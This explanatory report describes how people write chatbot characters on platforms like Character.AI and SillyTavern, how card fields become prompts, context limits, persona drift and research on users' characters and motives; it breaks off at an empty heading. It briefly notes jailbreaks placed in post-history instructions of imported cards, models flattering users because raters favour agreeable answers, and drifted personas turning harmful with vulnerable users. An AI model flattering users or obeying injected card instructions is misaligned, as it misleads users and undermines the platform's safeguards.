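# User-written chatbot characters: how people customise them, what they come to feel, and how platforms can design for it

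## Characters, companions and the people who write them

A user-authored character is a chatbot persona written by a user rather than by the company behind the chatbot. The user writes a name and a personality, and may also add a history and an opening scene. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) then replies as that character. Many people write a character for a story or a joke and soon forget it. Others talk to one character daily for months, as a friend or a romantic partner. A chatbot used this way is a companion, whether or not a company markets it as one.

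Users' control over chatbot characters has grown quickly. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, most such chatbots let people choose an avatar, a gender, a name and, within limits, a personality. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *I wanted it to feel more personal* that anyone who can write instructions in plain language can now change how a chatbot talks and what role it takes.

In the summer of 2024, Ayrin, a nursing student who goes by her online name, created a boyfriend character in ChatGPT. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) reports her case at length. Ayrin was living many time zones away from her husband when she saw a video of a woman flirting with ChatGPT. She signed up, opened the "personalization" settings and typed four short sentences telling ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend, be "dominant, possessive and protective", balance sweet with naughty, and end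 every sentence with emojis. The name, Leo, came out of the chat and happened to be her star sign. She had never used a chatbot before, but she had written in fan-fiction communities, and the sessions felt similar to her.

She had set Leo's role, temperament and writing style. The rest of his character developed in conversation, including invented rivals, pet names and a habit of quizzing her on anatomy before exams. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week in the app, and in one week her phone logged 56. The model, the company's rules and the limits on how much text the software could handle also turned out to matter, and she had not changed any of these.

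### What a model does when it plays a character

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible token, or word piece, is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from patterns in a vast amount of online writing.

To make the model write as a character, the platform sends it a description of the character, called the character definition, followed by the conversation so far and the user's new message. It sends the definition again with each message. Four sentences about a possessive boyfriend make the model more likely to produce the words such a boyfriend would write in a novel or a chat log. Other people are using the same model at the same time for tasks such as tax returns. The model produces Leo again from the text with every reply, and no separate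 Leo exists inside it between messages.

The model's training and its context window also affect every character. Training also uses people's ratings of the model's answers, and raters like agreeable answers, so chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, which Hill calls sycophancy. An author who asks for a stern mentor is therefore working against this tendency. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Ayrin's held around 30,000 words, which she and Leo filled in about a week. She then had to start a new conversation, which kept the outline of the relationship, because the four sentences were still in her settings, but lost the details. An imaginary blonde called Amanda, for example, came back as a brunette. Ayrin cried with friends each time, as if over a breakup, and by January 2025 she was on version 20 of Leo.

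### Three kinds of product

The products that let people write characters differ in who does the writing and who then talks to the result.

On character platforms such as Character.AI, the best known, and its rivals PolyBuzz and Chai, users write characters and publish them in a shared library, where strangers can chat with them. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) describes the site as half chatbot service and half social media, though its members meet almost exclusively through one another's chatbots. A Character.AI creator can fill in several fields: a name, a short description that works as a subtitle in listings, a greeting (the character's first message, which sets the scene), a long description of up to 500 characters, and a "definition" of up to 32,000. Most creators seem to leave the longer fields empty. In Lee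 and Joseph's sample, only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a definition, although a crawler can count only what creators leave visible. Because the library is public, the person who grows fond of a character is often not the person who wrote it, which is rarely true elsewhere.

Replika and Nomi belong to another group, apps built around one continuing companion. The company supplies the basic figure and the user adjusts it. In Replika, the user names the companion, dresses its avatar and specifies the relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also lists voice calls, augmented reality and a memory of past conversations among the features that promote intimacy. Replika lets users create several characters, although the product emphasises one.

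The third group is general assistants, which their companies mostly promote for work and everyday tasks. ChatGPT's custom instructions, which Ayrin used, are text that applies across conversations. OpenAI also lets people build GPTs, saved versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and Google offers a similar feature for Gemini called Gems. Meta's AI Studio lets people make their own AIs, which Skjuve and colleagues liken to Character.AI's approach. People can also create a persona without much of a plan. Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts whom Tait (2026) interviewed for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, said she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion". She began by asking Anthropic's assistant Claude to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, her partner was a customised Claude called Theodore, who had a woodworking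 hobby and a strong jaw.

Whether a chatbot is marketed as a companion or an assistant only loosely predicts how people use it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 people who had spent more than three hours a week on either Replika or ChatGPT for at least a month, and interviewed 30. Use broadly followed the branding, but some people had Replika help with their writing and some confided in ChatGPT. The sample consists of heavy users, many from online groups devoted to the chatbots, so the study shows that such crossover happens but not how common it is. Companies also combine the two kinds of product. xAI added ready-made companions to its Grok app in July 2025, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025).

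Because a character is largely text, users can also move it between platforms. Scott, a software engineer in Hill's article, was known for his relationship with a Replika named Sarina, and later had ChatGPT adopt her persona to give him coding advice with kissing emojis. Rob, another of Tait's interviewees, went further and wrote his own platform for his companion Lani, which draws on several language models at once. He fits none of the three groups. Few users could do what he did, and most depend on a company for everything except the character's text.

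### How many people, and how many characters

The newest figures for Character.AI come from its bankruptcy. In a sworn declaration of 13 October 2026, the chief executive said the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites these figures along with a count of some 163 million past and current users from another filing. The company expects to transfer adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories to a buyer if the court approves, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

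Character.AI's monthly user count has probably fallen, but the available figures don't show by how much. The New York Times reported over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) gave the same number in a complaint against the company in January 2026, but may have been repeating the older figure. The declaration's figure of 12 million is much lower but, as Rijo notes, undated. A fall would make sense, because Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, and by one estimate more than half of its users had been 24 or younger.

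Counts of characters are less reliable. The often-repeated total of over 18 million on Character.AI dates from October 2023, according to Contrary Research. The largest collection that researchers have described is Lee and Joseph's, which covers 3,023,955 characters and 1,266,245 users and was gathered between July 2024 and January 2025. They started with creators on the front page, worked through the lists of accounts each user followed, and took at most five characters from any one person, so the collection is incomplete. It still gives a sense of the typical case. The median user had made two characters and had four followers, and the median character had 373 interactions and one like.

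Most other figures count downloads and sign-ups, which are a poor measure of how many users stay. Replika had passed 30 million users by August 2024. PolyBuzz had 50.2 million downloads in 2025, according to AppTweak's *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025*. Companion apps, counted here to include Character.AI and PolyBuzz, had reached 220 million downloads worldwide by July 2025, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, as cited by Appetizer Mobile (2025).

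Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for support or companionship depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) put companionship at only 4%, compared with 42% for searching for information. Three months later, an Elon University poll found that 27% used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a category that included amusing oneself and getting advice, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). A third of that group, or about 9% of adults, considered their AI a friend. Pew's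 4% is the safer starting point for estimating how many people have a continuing relationship with a companion, though it includes people who wrote none of their companion's character.

It is even harder to find out how many users of general assistants write personas, but one survey gives a rough indication. Skjuve and colleagues asked 1,071 people in the US and UK, all with some experience of social AI, whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way, beyond one-off prompts. About a fifth said yes. These were paid participants on a research website, so the figure should not be generalised to the public.

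### Customisation, attachment and control

Customisation means the changes a user makes on purpose, while automatic adaptation is what the system does by itself, such as storing a detail from an earlier chat and bringing it up later. Skjuve and colleagues distinguish the two because deliberate changes give people a sense of agency and often of ownership. In practice they overlap. Many of the 169 people whose answers they analysed described customising as a joint process between themselves and the AI, and Ayrin did not choose the name Leo. The company's own changes to the model are a third influence, and they could alter Leo even if Ayrin left her four sentences unchanged. Early in 2025, after updates at OpenAI, Leo became more flattering. Ayrin had valued being told when she was wrong, and she stopped trusting the advice, according to Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she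 ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times follow-up.

Three terms from psychology and media research recur in studies of what users feel. The first, "parasocial relationship", means a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who cannot know the person in return, such as a viewer's fondness for a newsreader. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* applies the term to AI companions on the grounds that they lack emotional reciprocity and genuine agency. The term fits imperfectly because Leo, unlike a newsreader, replied to Ayrin at any hour and talked about Ayrin's own day. Lee and Joseph hedge by writing "(para)social".

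Attachment, in the strict sense, is a bond in which a person seeks closeness, comfort and security from a figure and feels distress at separation. Ayrin's bond with Leo fits much of this definition. She turned to him after a colleague showed her pornography on a night shift, and she grieved whenever a version of him ended. Many writers use the word for any strong bond, so a study that reports "attachment" may have measured something weaker.

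Some people seem to become attached to chatbots without anthropomorphising them, that is, without treating them as having human minds. Earlier research on Replika found deeper attachment among users who saw it as more humanlike, but Ayrin told Hill that she did not believe Leo was real, only that his effects on her were. Manoli and colleagues saw this often enough to name it "bounded personhood", meaning deep attachment to a chatbot together with a denial that it has real human qualities. If they are right, many users already accept that they are talking to software, and there is no strong reason to expect a notice reminding them of this to loosen the bond.

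The central design problem is that the features that let people get what they want from a character may also deepen a bond that the company controls. Skjuve and colleagues found that many users credited customisation with better support, more autonomy and a closer relationship, but they warn of "pseudo-autonomy", an illusion of control over a system whose limits somebody else sets. The study relied on users' written accounts of their own experience and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that customising caused the closeness. The evidence for a commercial incentive is stronger. Character.AI made $5.3 million in revenue in August 2026, with about $2.5 million from advertising, which earns more the longer people stay, and $2.8 million from subscriptions.

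A generous set of options is not necessarily a trap. Some people in Skjuve and colleagues' study customised their AI to push back, which a company would be unlikely to choose if it wanted only to flatter them into staying. Ayrin's conversations with Leo tapered off after the updates, while she was making friends in a Reddit community she had founded for people with AI partners, and she cancelled her subscription in June 2025. But the feature she had most wanted, a longer memory, was also the one most plainly tied to a price. She told a co-worker that she would pay a thousand dollars a month for Leo never to forget. OpenAI's $200 plan gave her a couple of extra weeks with each version of him.

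## Writing a character and how the text becomes behaviour

Ayrin wrote Leo in one text box. Products made for characters usually offer a form with eight or more fields, and only some of what an author types there reaches the language model. The rest is for people browsing the library. An author who doesn't know which fields reach the model may spend time on text that doesn't affect how the character talks.

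The forms resemble one another, partly because hobbyists settled on a shared file format, the character card. Luker's *Character Card Basics*, the documentation of one app that reads such cards, describes version 2 of the format (V2) as a widely adopted community standard. A V2 card is typically a PNG portrait of the character with the text stored inside the file. In the code of Chabeau, another chat program, a V2 card has six basic fields: name, description, personality, scenario, first message and example dialogue. Tags, creator's notes and several other fields are optional.

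### Field by field

The name should be short. SillyTavern, an open-source program that people install themselves and connect to a model of their choice, puts the name at the start of every message the character writes. JanitorAI, a character platform, lets authors use one name in the listing and another in the chat. Its guide *The Basics* gives the example of a character listed as "Dan Smith | Retired Lawyer" who goes by Dan in the chat.

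Most of the character goes into the description. The software sends it with every request, so SillyTavern's *Character Design* recommends putting all the important facts there, in any style and at any length. SillyTavern has a separate personality box for a brief summary, such as "Cheerful, cunning, provocative". JanitorAI instead puts traits, looks and backstory in a single box called Personality. The scenario field holds the circumstances of the conversation, such as the place, the period or how the character knows the user.

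Authors most easily waste effort on the public biography. On JanitorAI it can include coloured text and links to image galleries, but none of it goes to the model. Storychat, a similar platform, gives authors a table that shows who each field is for and how much it affects the AI. The description has the biggest effect, the first message has a large effect and the biography has none. Other platforms could put the same information in a label beside each field.

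The greeting opens the scene for the user and gives the model a sample to imitate. SillyTavern recommends a long greeting because it makes very short replies less likely later. JanitorAI suggests writing it in the third person, which helps keep the model from writing the user's lines. V2 cards can hold several greetings for the user to choose from. OniiChat points out to its creators that the greeting can be almost all that defines a character with few other details. This may be the normal case on Character.AI, since so few characters there have a visible definition.

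Example dialogue shows the model how the character speaks. The author writes one or more short exchanges between the character and a user, with placeholders for their names.

A lorebook holds background that the character needs only now and then. Each entry has keywords, and the software inserts the entry when one of them appears in the recent conversation. It leaves out the entry's title and keywords, so SillyTavern's *World Info* advises authors to make each entry understandable by itself. Inserting an entry doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Authors can also set the probability that an entry is inserted. The guide gives the example of an Elder God that has a 1% chance of waking each time somebody mentions it. Storychat allows five entries per character on its cheaper plans and 100 on the more expensive ones, with up to five keywords per entry.

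The user persona describes the person the user is pretending to be. Storychat suggests writing one line each for name, gender, appearance, personality and tastes, and users can keep several personas and switch between them mid-chat. According to SillyTavern's *Personas*, users can also lock a persona to one conversation, so that someone who plays a knight in one story isn't also a knight in another.

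Storychat makes authors choose whether a character is public or private before they publish it. This setting controls who can find the character and does not affect its behaviour, but it can matter a good deal to the author. Someone writing a companion may well include facts about their own life, which is a reason to make private the default. However, a platform that depends on its shared library has an incentive to make characters public by default.

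### An adjective and a sample exchange

Here is a small character, invented for this purpose, with every field that reaches the model.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Nora |
| Description | Nora Beck, 58, repairs bicycles in a shed behind the ferry terminal. She spent twenty years as a ship's engineer and never throws a part away. |
| Personality | Grumpy, patient |
| Scenario | A wet Tuesday in November. The user has wheeled in a bicycle with squealing brakes. |
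| Greeting | Nora doesn't look up from the wheel on her bench. "Shut the door, you're letting the rain in. What's it doing?" |
| Example dialogue | A customer asks whether a new chain can wait until spring. Nora answers: "It can. Your knees can't. Leave it with me till four." |
| Lorebook entry (keywords: ferry, island) | The last ferry to the island leaves at six. Nora's brother Piet pilots it, and the two haven't spoken since August. |
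| User persona | Sam, 30, new in town, knows nothing about bicycles. |

Suppose Sam asks Nora whether it would be better to buy a new bicycle. If she is described only as "grumpy", the model can draw on every grumpy character in its training text, because the word doesn't specify how she shows it. She might roll her eyes for a paragraph and complain about young people, or she might snap once and then apologise, since the model tends to be agreeable.

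The sample exchange gives the model much more to go on than a label does, because a language model works by continuing text. It shows that Nora answers the question first, speaks in very short sentences, and offers help along with the rudeness. A reply in this pattern might be "No. New pads. Sit down, it's ten minutes." (Both versions of Nora's answer are made up.)

A model may copy the wording of sample dialogue as well as its manner, and have Nora say that every repair will be ready at four. A single exchange about a chain also gives the model little guidance on how Nora would take news of a death, where a trait word like "patient" might help. It makes sense to write both traits and samples, and to choose samples that differ from one another.

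### How the pieces become one prompt

When Sam presses send, the model receives much more than Sam's message. The software combines it with everything else into a single text, the prompt. SillyTavern's *Prompts* lists what can go into one, from the main instructions at the start to the final instructions at the end. Products differ in the details, but a typical assembly runs like this:

1. The software begins with the main instructions, which tell the model that it is playing a role, how to format its replies and what to avoid. On a commercial platform the company writes these, and users normally never see them.
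2. It fits the name, description, personality and scenario into a template and replaces the placeholders with "Nora" and "Sam".
3. It adds the user persona.
4. It searches the latest messages for lorebook keywords. If Sam has just mentioned missing the ferry, the entry about Piet goes in.
5. It adds any summary or saved memories from earlier in the chat and, if there is room, the example dialogue.
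6. It adds the conversation itself, keeping the newest messages and leaving out the oldest if they don't all fit.
7. It may put a last set of instructions after the conversation.
8. The model writes Nora's reply. The software adds the reply to the conversation, and the whole assembly happens again with Sam's next message.

SillyTavern places higher-priority lorebook entries closer to the end of the prompt because, according to its guide, text there has more impact on the reply. V2 cards can carry their own main instructions and also "post-history instructions", which use the same effect by going after the conversation. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) gives the example of a line saying that a character refuses to fight, which a placeholder can combine with the user's usual instructions. It mentions jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's restrictions,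 as another use of the post-history field. A platform that accepts imported cards therefore lets strangers write in an influential part of the prompt, and it has good reason to treat both instruction fields with more suspicion than a description.

Designers also have to decide how much of the finished prompt an author may see. *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatLab, a research website that shows nearly all of it. The researchers built the site and tested it with 22 lonely adults for seven to ten days. Participants filled in optional boxes about themselves and the chatbot they wanted. The site turned their answers into a bulleted prompt, which they could edit directly or have GPT-4 polish. The researchers kept the hints open-ended because they feared people would otherwise pick ready-made options instead of working out what they wanted.

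Showing the prompt helps an author find out why a character misbehaves, for example when two fields contradict each other, but it puts off people who only want to write a personality. Commercial platforms also have a reason to hide their safety instructions, since anyone who can read them can look for ways round them. As a compromise, a platform could show the author's own text as the model receives it, with the token count, and keep the company's part hidden.

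### A budget of 8,000 tokens

Everything in the prompt has to fit in the context window along with the reply. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens, about what Storychat gives its free users. The character definition takes 1,200, the user persona 100 and the lorebook entries 400, and the software reserves 300 for the reply. That leaves 6,000 tokens for the conversation, or 40 messages of 150 tokens, 20 from each side. If the platform's hidden instructions take another 600 tokens, only 36 messages fit.

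The longer the definition, the less of the conversation the model can take into account. Doubling the definition to 2,400 tokens would leave room for 32 messages. JanitorAI recommends staying under 2,500 "permanent" tokens, which go into every prompt and include the scenario, the chat memory and the user persona. At SillyTavern's rule of thumb of three to four characters per token, a full 32,000-character definition on Character.AI would take up 8,000 to 10,700 tokens, leaving no room for messages in this window.

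A bigger window leaves much more room, because the fixed parts still take up the same amount of space. The sizes below are the standard ones for Storychat's four plans, rounded, and the other figures are the same as above.

| Context window | Left for the conversation | Messages of 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (Free) | 6,000 | 40 |
| 16,000 (Silver) | 14,000 | 93 |
| 32,000 (Gold) | 30,000 | 200 |
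| 64,000 (Platinum) | 62,000 | 413 |

When the context window fills up, SillyTavern first drops the example dialogue, one block at a time, unless the user has set it to keep them. It then drops the oldest messages, beginning with the greeting. It keeps the name, description, personality and scenario. After 300 messages, the prompt will therefore still describe Nora as a former ship's engineer, but it will no longer include message 12, in which Sam told her about a new job.

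Losing the greeting matters most for characters that consist of little else. On a platform that treats the greeting as an ordinary message, it disappears after a few dozen messages, and the model then mostly imitates its own earlier replies.

The software can preserve some of what would otherwise be lost by having a model condense the older messages into a few hundred tokens and putting that summary in the prompt. If a 600-token summary replaces the first 40 messages, it takes up a tenth of the space. But the summary also leaves things out, most likely small details. A summary of Ayrin's chats, for example, might well have kept the rival Amanda but omitted the colour of her hair.

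Pinned memories deal with this by letting the user choose which facts stay in every prompt. "Amanda is blonde" takes up only a handful of tokens. According to Blockchain News, Character.AI gives all users a 400-character box for such facts, which makes recall more likely but doesn't guarantee it. General assistants draw on a wider range of material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region. Some products also keep long-term records of the relationship, which raise their own questions about privacy and control.

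### Persona drift

Persona drift is a character's gradual departure from its definition, which can happen even while the definition is still in the prompt. After a hundred messages, Nora may be chatty, eager to please and fond of long paragraphs, even though "grumpy" is still in her card.

Characters may drift partly because the definition becomes a smaller share of the text that the model works from. Before the conversation starts, the 1,200 tokens of definition make up about 70% of that text, leaving aside the hidden instructions. Once the window is full they make up 16%, and in a full window of 64,000 tokens less than 2%. Most of the rest is conversation, including the character's own replies. The model tends to continue those too, so one slightly out-of-character reply makes another more likely. A longer memory therefore helps with forgotten facts but may not reduce drift, and may even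 make it worse.

Experiments support part of this account. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two models of that time, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They traced the drift partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The opening instructions received less attention as the conversation grew.

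In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models in much longer dialogues, of more than 100 rounds. Fidelity to the persona still declined, especially when the model also had a task to carry out, and the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. A character who helps with homework may therefore lose its personality sooner than one who only chats.

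These characters fall back to the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this assistant inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 kinds of character and recorded its activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the ordinary assistant, with roles such as consultant near the assistant end and ghosts and other fantastical figures near the other. The researchers could then follow a model's position along this line during a conversation. Coding sessions kept it near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move it away, and its behaviour sometimes became strange or harmful.

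These two studies use "drift" for opposite changes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured characters fading into the assistant, while Lu and colleagues measured the assistant turning into something else. A companion platform has to worry about both. Lu and colleagues steadied their models by keeping the activations within a fixed range. This method suits a general assistant better than a platform whose characters include villains and ghosts, because applying it to every character would presumably also make it harder for Nora to be grumpy.

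A simpler remedy is to repeat the important part near the end of the prompt. Post-history instructions do this, and so does SillyTavern's "author's note", text that the user can insert at any position and as often as they like. A line such as "Nora answers in three short sentences at most" uses about a dozen tokens each time. Trimming an occasional bad reply also helps, because it removes the example before the model can copy it.

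### What the author cannot decide

The same card can produce quite different characters on different models. According to SillyTavern, any relevant detail can be used, but how well it is used depends on how powerful the model is. ChatLab let participants choose the model and the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a low temperature Nora becomes predictable, and at a very high one she may stop making sense. Many consumer platforms make both choices for the author or offer a short menu.

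The company can also change the model later. In 2026 Character.AI withdrew several models that users liked and replaced them with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user told 404 Media, for *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, that the new model felt generic and tended to narrate action without taking much part in dialogue. One user's impression can't show how common the problem was, but character authors couldn't have caused it, since their definitions hadn't changed. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese-language community whose members exchange prompt guides and compare persona settings. When an update alters a partner's personality, they try to work out together what happened. The effect of such changes on people who are attached to a character is a separate and more serious matter.

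Platform rules limit the author too. If the hidden instructions forbid violence, a pirate captain may come across as mild and attentive. Such rules are often justified, but an author who can't see them can't tell whether a rule or a badly written card caused the behaviour. A short notice that a content rule affected a reply would save people from rewriting a description that wasn't at fault.

The person chatting also has a large influence. *Character Book*, Character.AI's own guide for creators, lists four things that shape a reply: the character's attributes, its training from conversations, the user's persona and the current context. In the guide's example, a character carefully written to play a word game may go along with a user who starts talking about something else.

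Regenerated replies make this influence stronger. Because the software picks among likely tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce different replies, and many products let users ask for another until they like one. The reply they keep becomes part of the conversation. A user who always keeps the warmest of three versions will soon have a noticeably softer Nora without editing the card. For a private companion, this is a form of customisation, perhaps the easiest, and users can easily do it without noticing.

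Ratings may spread the effect to other users. *Character Book* gives star ratings as an example of how conversations train a character, and describes user feedback as slowly influencing the character's responses. The guide is undated and may not match the current product. If a platform works this way, users who like flattery can gradually change a character that its author meant to be blunt. Applying each user's ratings only to their own chats would protect the author's intention, but the platform would learn less from its users as a whole.

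### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

All of this is prompting, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples until the behaviour is part of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. To fine-tune Nora, someone would need a large set of conversations in her voice, computing time, and a model they have permission to change.

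For most people writing a character, prompting is the better choice. A change to the description takes effect with the next message, and the author can read the whole text and use it with another model. Fine-tuning is better for manner and consistency, because it can teach a style that is hard to put into words and doesn't use up the context window. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models by rewarding them for staying in persona across a whole conversation. This cut inconsistency by more than 55% in the roles of a patient, a student and a social chat partner. The training targeted consistency in general, so a platform could use the method once for all its characters.

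That division of labour suits a service with millions of characters, since training and running a separate model for each would be expensive. The company tunes one model for role play, and the cards define each character. Hobbyists who use their own computers can both tune the model and write the cards. Pang and colleagues describe Discord communities of more than 50,000 members around programs such as SillyTavern and KoboldAI, where people adjust models and prompts for romantic conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also keep the exact version that a character was written for, which users of Character.AI could not do when Pipsqueak 2 arrived.

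## What users create, and what they want from it

Character.AI's public library shows what people write when they can create almost any character. In the collection Lee and Joseph gathered from it, the most used character is Scaramouche, a villain from the video game Genshin Impact, with 457 million interactions. His greeting suggests that the user has a death wish. The top ten also includes a bully called Alice, a billionaire chief executive and a psychologist who asks what brings the user here today.

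Only 1.6% of the characters in the library account for over 80% of all interactions, so the characters people write can differ a good deal from the ones they choose to talk to.

### Fan characters, crushes and mafia bosses

Many characters come from a fandom, the following of a particular fictional world or celebrity. Lee and Joseph analysed the 2,135,118 English greetings longer than 50 letters, written by about a million creators. Software picked out the names in each greeting and grouped those that often appeared together. Three language models then helped match the names to fandoms. By the loosest count, 53.8% of greetings contained a name from a fandom. Under a stricter rule, a greeting had to contain a fandom name of two or more words, or two names from the same fandom, and 25.5% did.

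The true share of characters drawn from fandoms is probably nearer the higher figure. When people checked a small sample of greetings in which the software had found no fandom name, they linked half to a fandom. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 randomly chosen English-language characters, and 57% came from an existing fandom. In Lee and Joseph's data, anime and other animated series account for 39% of interactions with fan characters, video games for 17%, and real people, mostly K-pop singers, for about a tenth.

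Lee and Joseph also looked for tropes, the stock situations of popular fiction, by hiding the names and having software group similar greetings. The most used tropes include a first meeting with a stranger, a secret crush at high school, a mafia romance, an arranged marriage and the adoption of someone who is half human and half cat. People who checked the software's labels agreed with 69% of them, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The groups are therefore meaningful, but their exact sizes aren't reliable.

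The school romances tend to be shy and innocent. Stories about existing boyfriends and husbands are rougher. Some of the men are supportive, but others are jealous or abusive, and one group of greetings is about a boyfriend who would rather play video games than pay attention to the user. Other greetings let the user play a transgender person coming out, or an autistic person whose partner comforts them during a meltdown. In a more worrying group, someone catches the user self-harming and comforts them. Lee and Joseph notice that users in such scenes often don't ask for help, but somebody finds out and insists on giving it. That may appeal to people who find it hard to ask.

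### Who has the power

Greetings often put the user in the weaker position. Lee and Joseph had two graduate students, who didn't know the purpose of the task, read 300 greetings each. The students judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. They saw the user as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%, so most greetings gave no clear signal about gender. The wording also fits this pattern, as "you" tends to be described as a friend, a new student or alone, while the other characters are described as bullies, rude or cold.

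Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 characters between April and August 2025 and manually analysed a sample of the most popular ones and a random sample.

| What the character's text contains | Most popular (1,468) | Random (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship, or the suggestion of one | 63% | 51% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
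| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school or other educational setting | 20% | 14% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

Romance, danger and possessiveness are more common among the characters that people use most. Fan characters are less common there, perhaps partly because many creators write their own version of the same anime hero, which splits the audience. The site index the researchers started from also left out some popular franchises, such as Harry Potter.

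The category of violence is broad, covering both a gangster who is dangerous to everyone except the user and a boyfriend who hits the user. Kieserman and colleagues found little graphic language in either. Both studies point out that romance novels and fan fiction have long used the same plots. In many of these plots, the cruel man is an obstacle to overcome. For example, one character in the random sample is abusive and unloving until the user finds a way to make him fall in love. Someone can enjoy this story without wanting such a partner, just as someone can enjoy crime novels without wanting a murder.

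But unlike a novel, a chatbot story has no author controlling where it goes. Kieserman and colleagues cite a Reddit user who was upset when a character described coercive sex. Lee and Joseph worry that women who become dependent on a companion may spend a lot of time in the weaker role. The concern is reasonable, but neither study measured how this affects users.

Kieserman and colleagues overstate how many characters are minors. In their discussion, they describe an overwhelming majority as explicitly under age and put 20% between 13 and 17. But the 20% is a share of only the characters whose text gives an age. Fewer than a quarter of characters have a stated age, so those stated to be 13 to 17 make up about 5% of the popular sample. Some characters in school stories may also be minors without a stated age. Minors are still a minority, but a platform has to take sexual content involving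 any of them seriously.

### What a greeting can't show

Both studies describe what creators wrote, but conversations can depart from it. The "you" in a public greeting is whoever opens the chat. A creator who casts that person as a frightened assistant may be writing for strangers, so the greeting is weak evidence of how the creator likes to be treated. The popularity of such characters is better evidence of what users enjoy, but it doesn't show how users play the part.

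*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who refused the weaker role that a character's greeting gave her. The character towers over her and says, smirking, that she isn't very intimidating. She replies by turning his blood into dishwasher liquid. A count based only on greetings would still put her in the weaker role.

The model can also create an imbalance that the user didn't write. Another user specified that a character was 5 feet 3 inches tall, two inches shorter than the user. The character still towered over them in the chat, presumably because men often tower over their partners in the romances the model was trained on.

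Neither collection includes private characters, which may well be the more personal ones. The data predate Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, so school stories may be less common there now.

### What users say they get out of it

Ma and colleagues studied 22,374 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit to find out why people chat with these characters. Three researchers worked out the categories by hand, and GPT-4o-mini then labelled all the posts. The most common motive was to have a romantic, friendly or family relationship that the person might not have otherwise (2,997 posts). The next most common were managing emotions (2,387), taking part in a fictional world (1,701), help with creative work (1,696) and violent play (1,254). These counts are rough and probably too high. In a test on 400 posts, the model marked 134 instances of a motive, while the researchers accepted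 only 86.

Ma and colleagues describe the user as both performer and director. As a performer, the user plays a character, who may be close to their real self or may be a dragon or a ghost. One lesbian user enjoyed romances with male characters because the person in the story wasn't her. As a director, the user also shapes the chatbot's character. People rewrite replies, delete the ones that spoil the scene and remind the model of the plot every few messages. One user had to take over a character who kept watching and thinking instead of eating his steak.

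Role-play can be practice for real life. A user who was questioning their gender tried out he/him pronouns with the characters and realised that he was trans. In Kieserman and colleagues' Reddit material, someone replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes. The user valued doing this where nobody could get hurt, and said it had become an important part of their recovery.

Writers valued being surprised by their characters. One said the story no longer consisted only of their own ideas, though they could still steer it. Others used characters to get past writer's block or practise dialogue. A toymaker sold plush animals that each came with a character to talk to.

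Many people also came for comfort. One user worked through trauma with Character.AI while seeing a therapist. Another was glad to express feelings to something that would never tell anyone. That sense of privacy helps people talk, but it is only partly justified, since Character.AI stores the chats. Some users keep their real names out of their personas in case somebody they know sees the conversation.

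Users also wanted more control over sex and romance. Some complained that a character proposed marriage after a single compliment, or flirted in what was meant to be a family scene. Far more complained that the filters interrupted a kiss or a cuddle. These accounts show a range of experiences but not how common each one is. Of the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, 830 came from a small forum and keyword searches about "addiction".

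### People who customise an assistant

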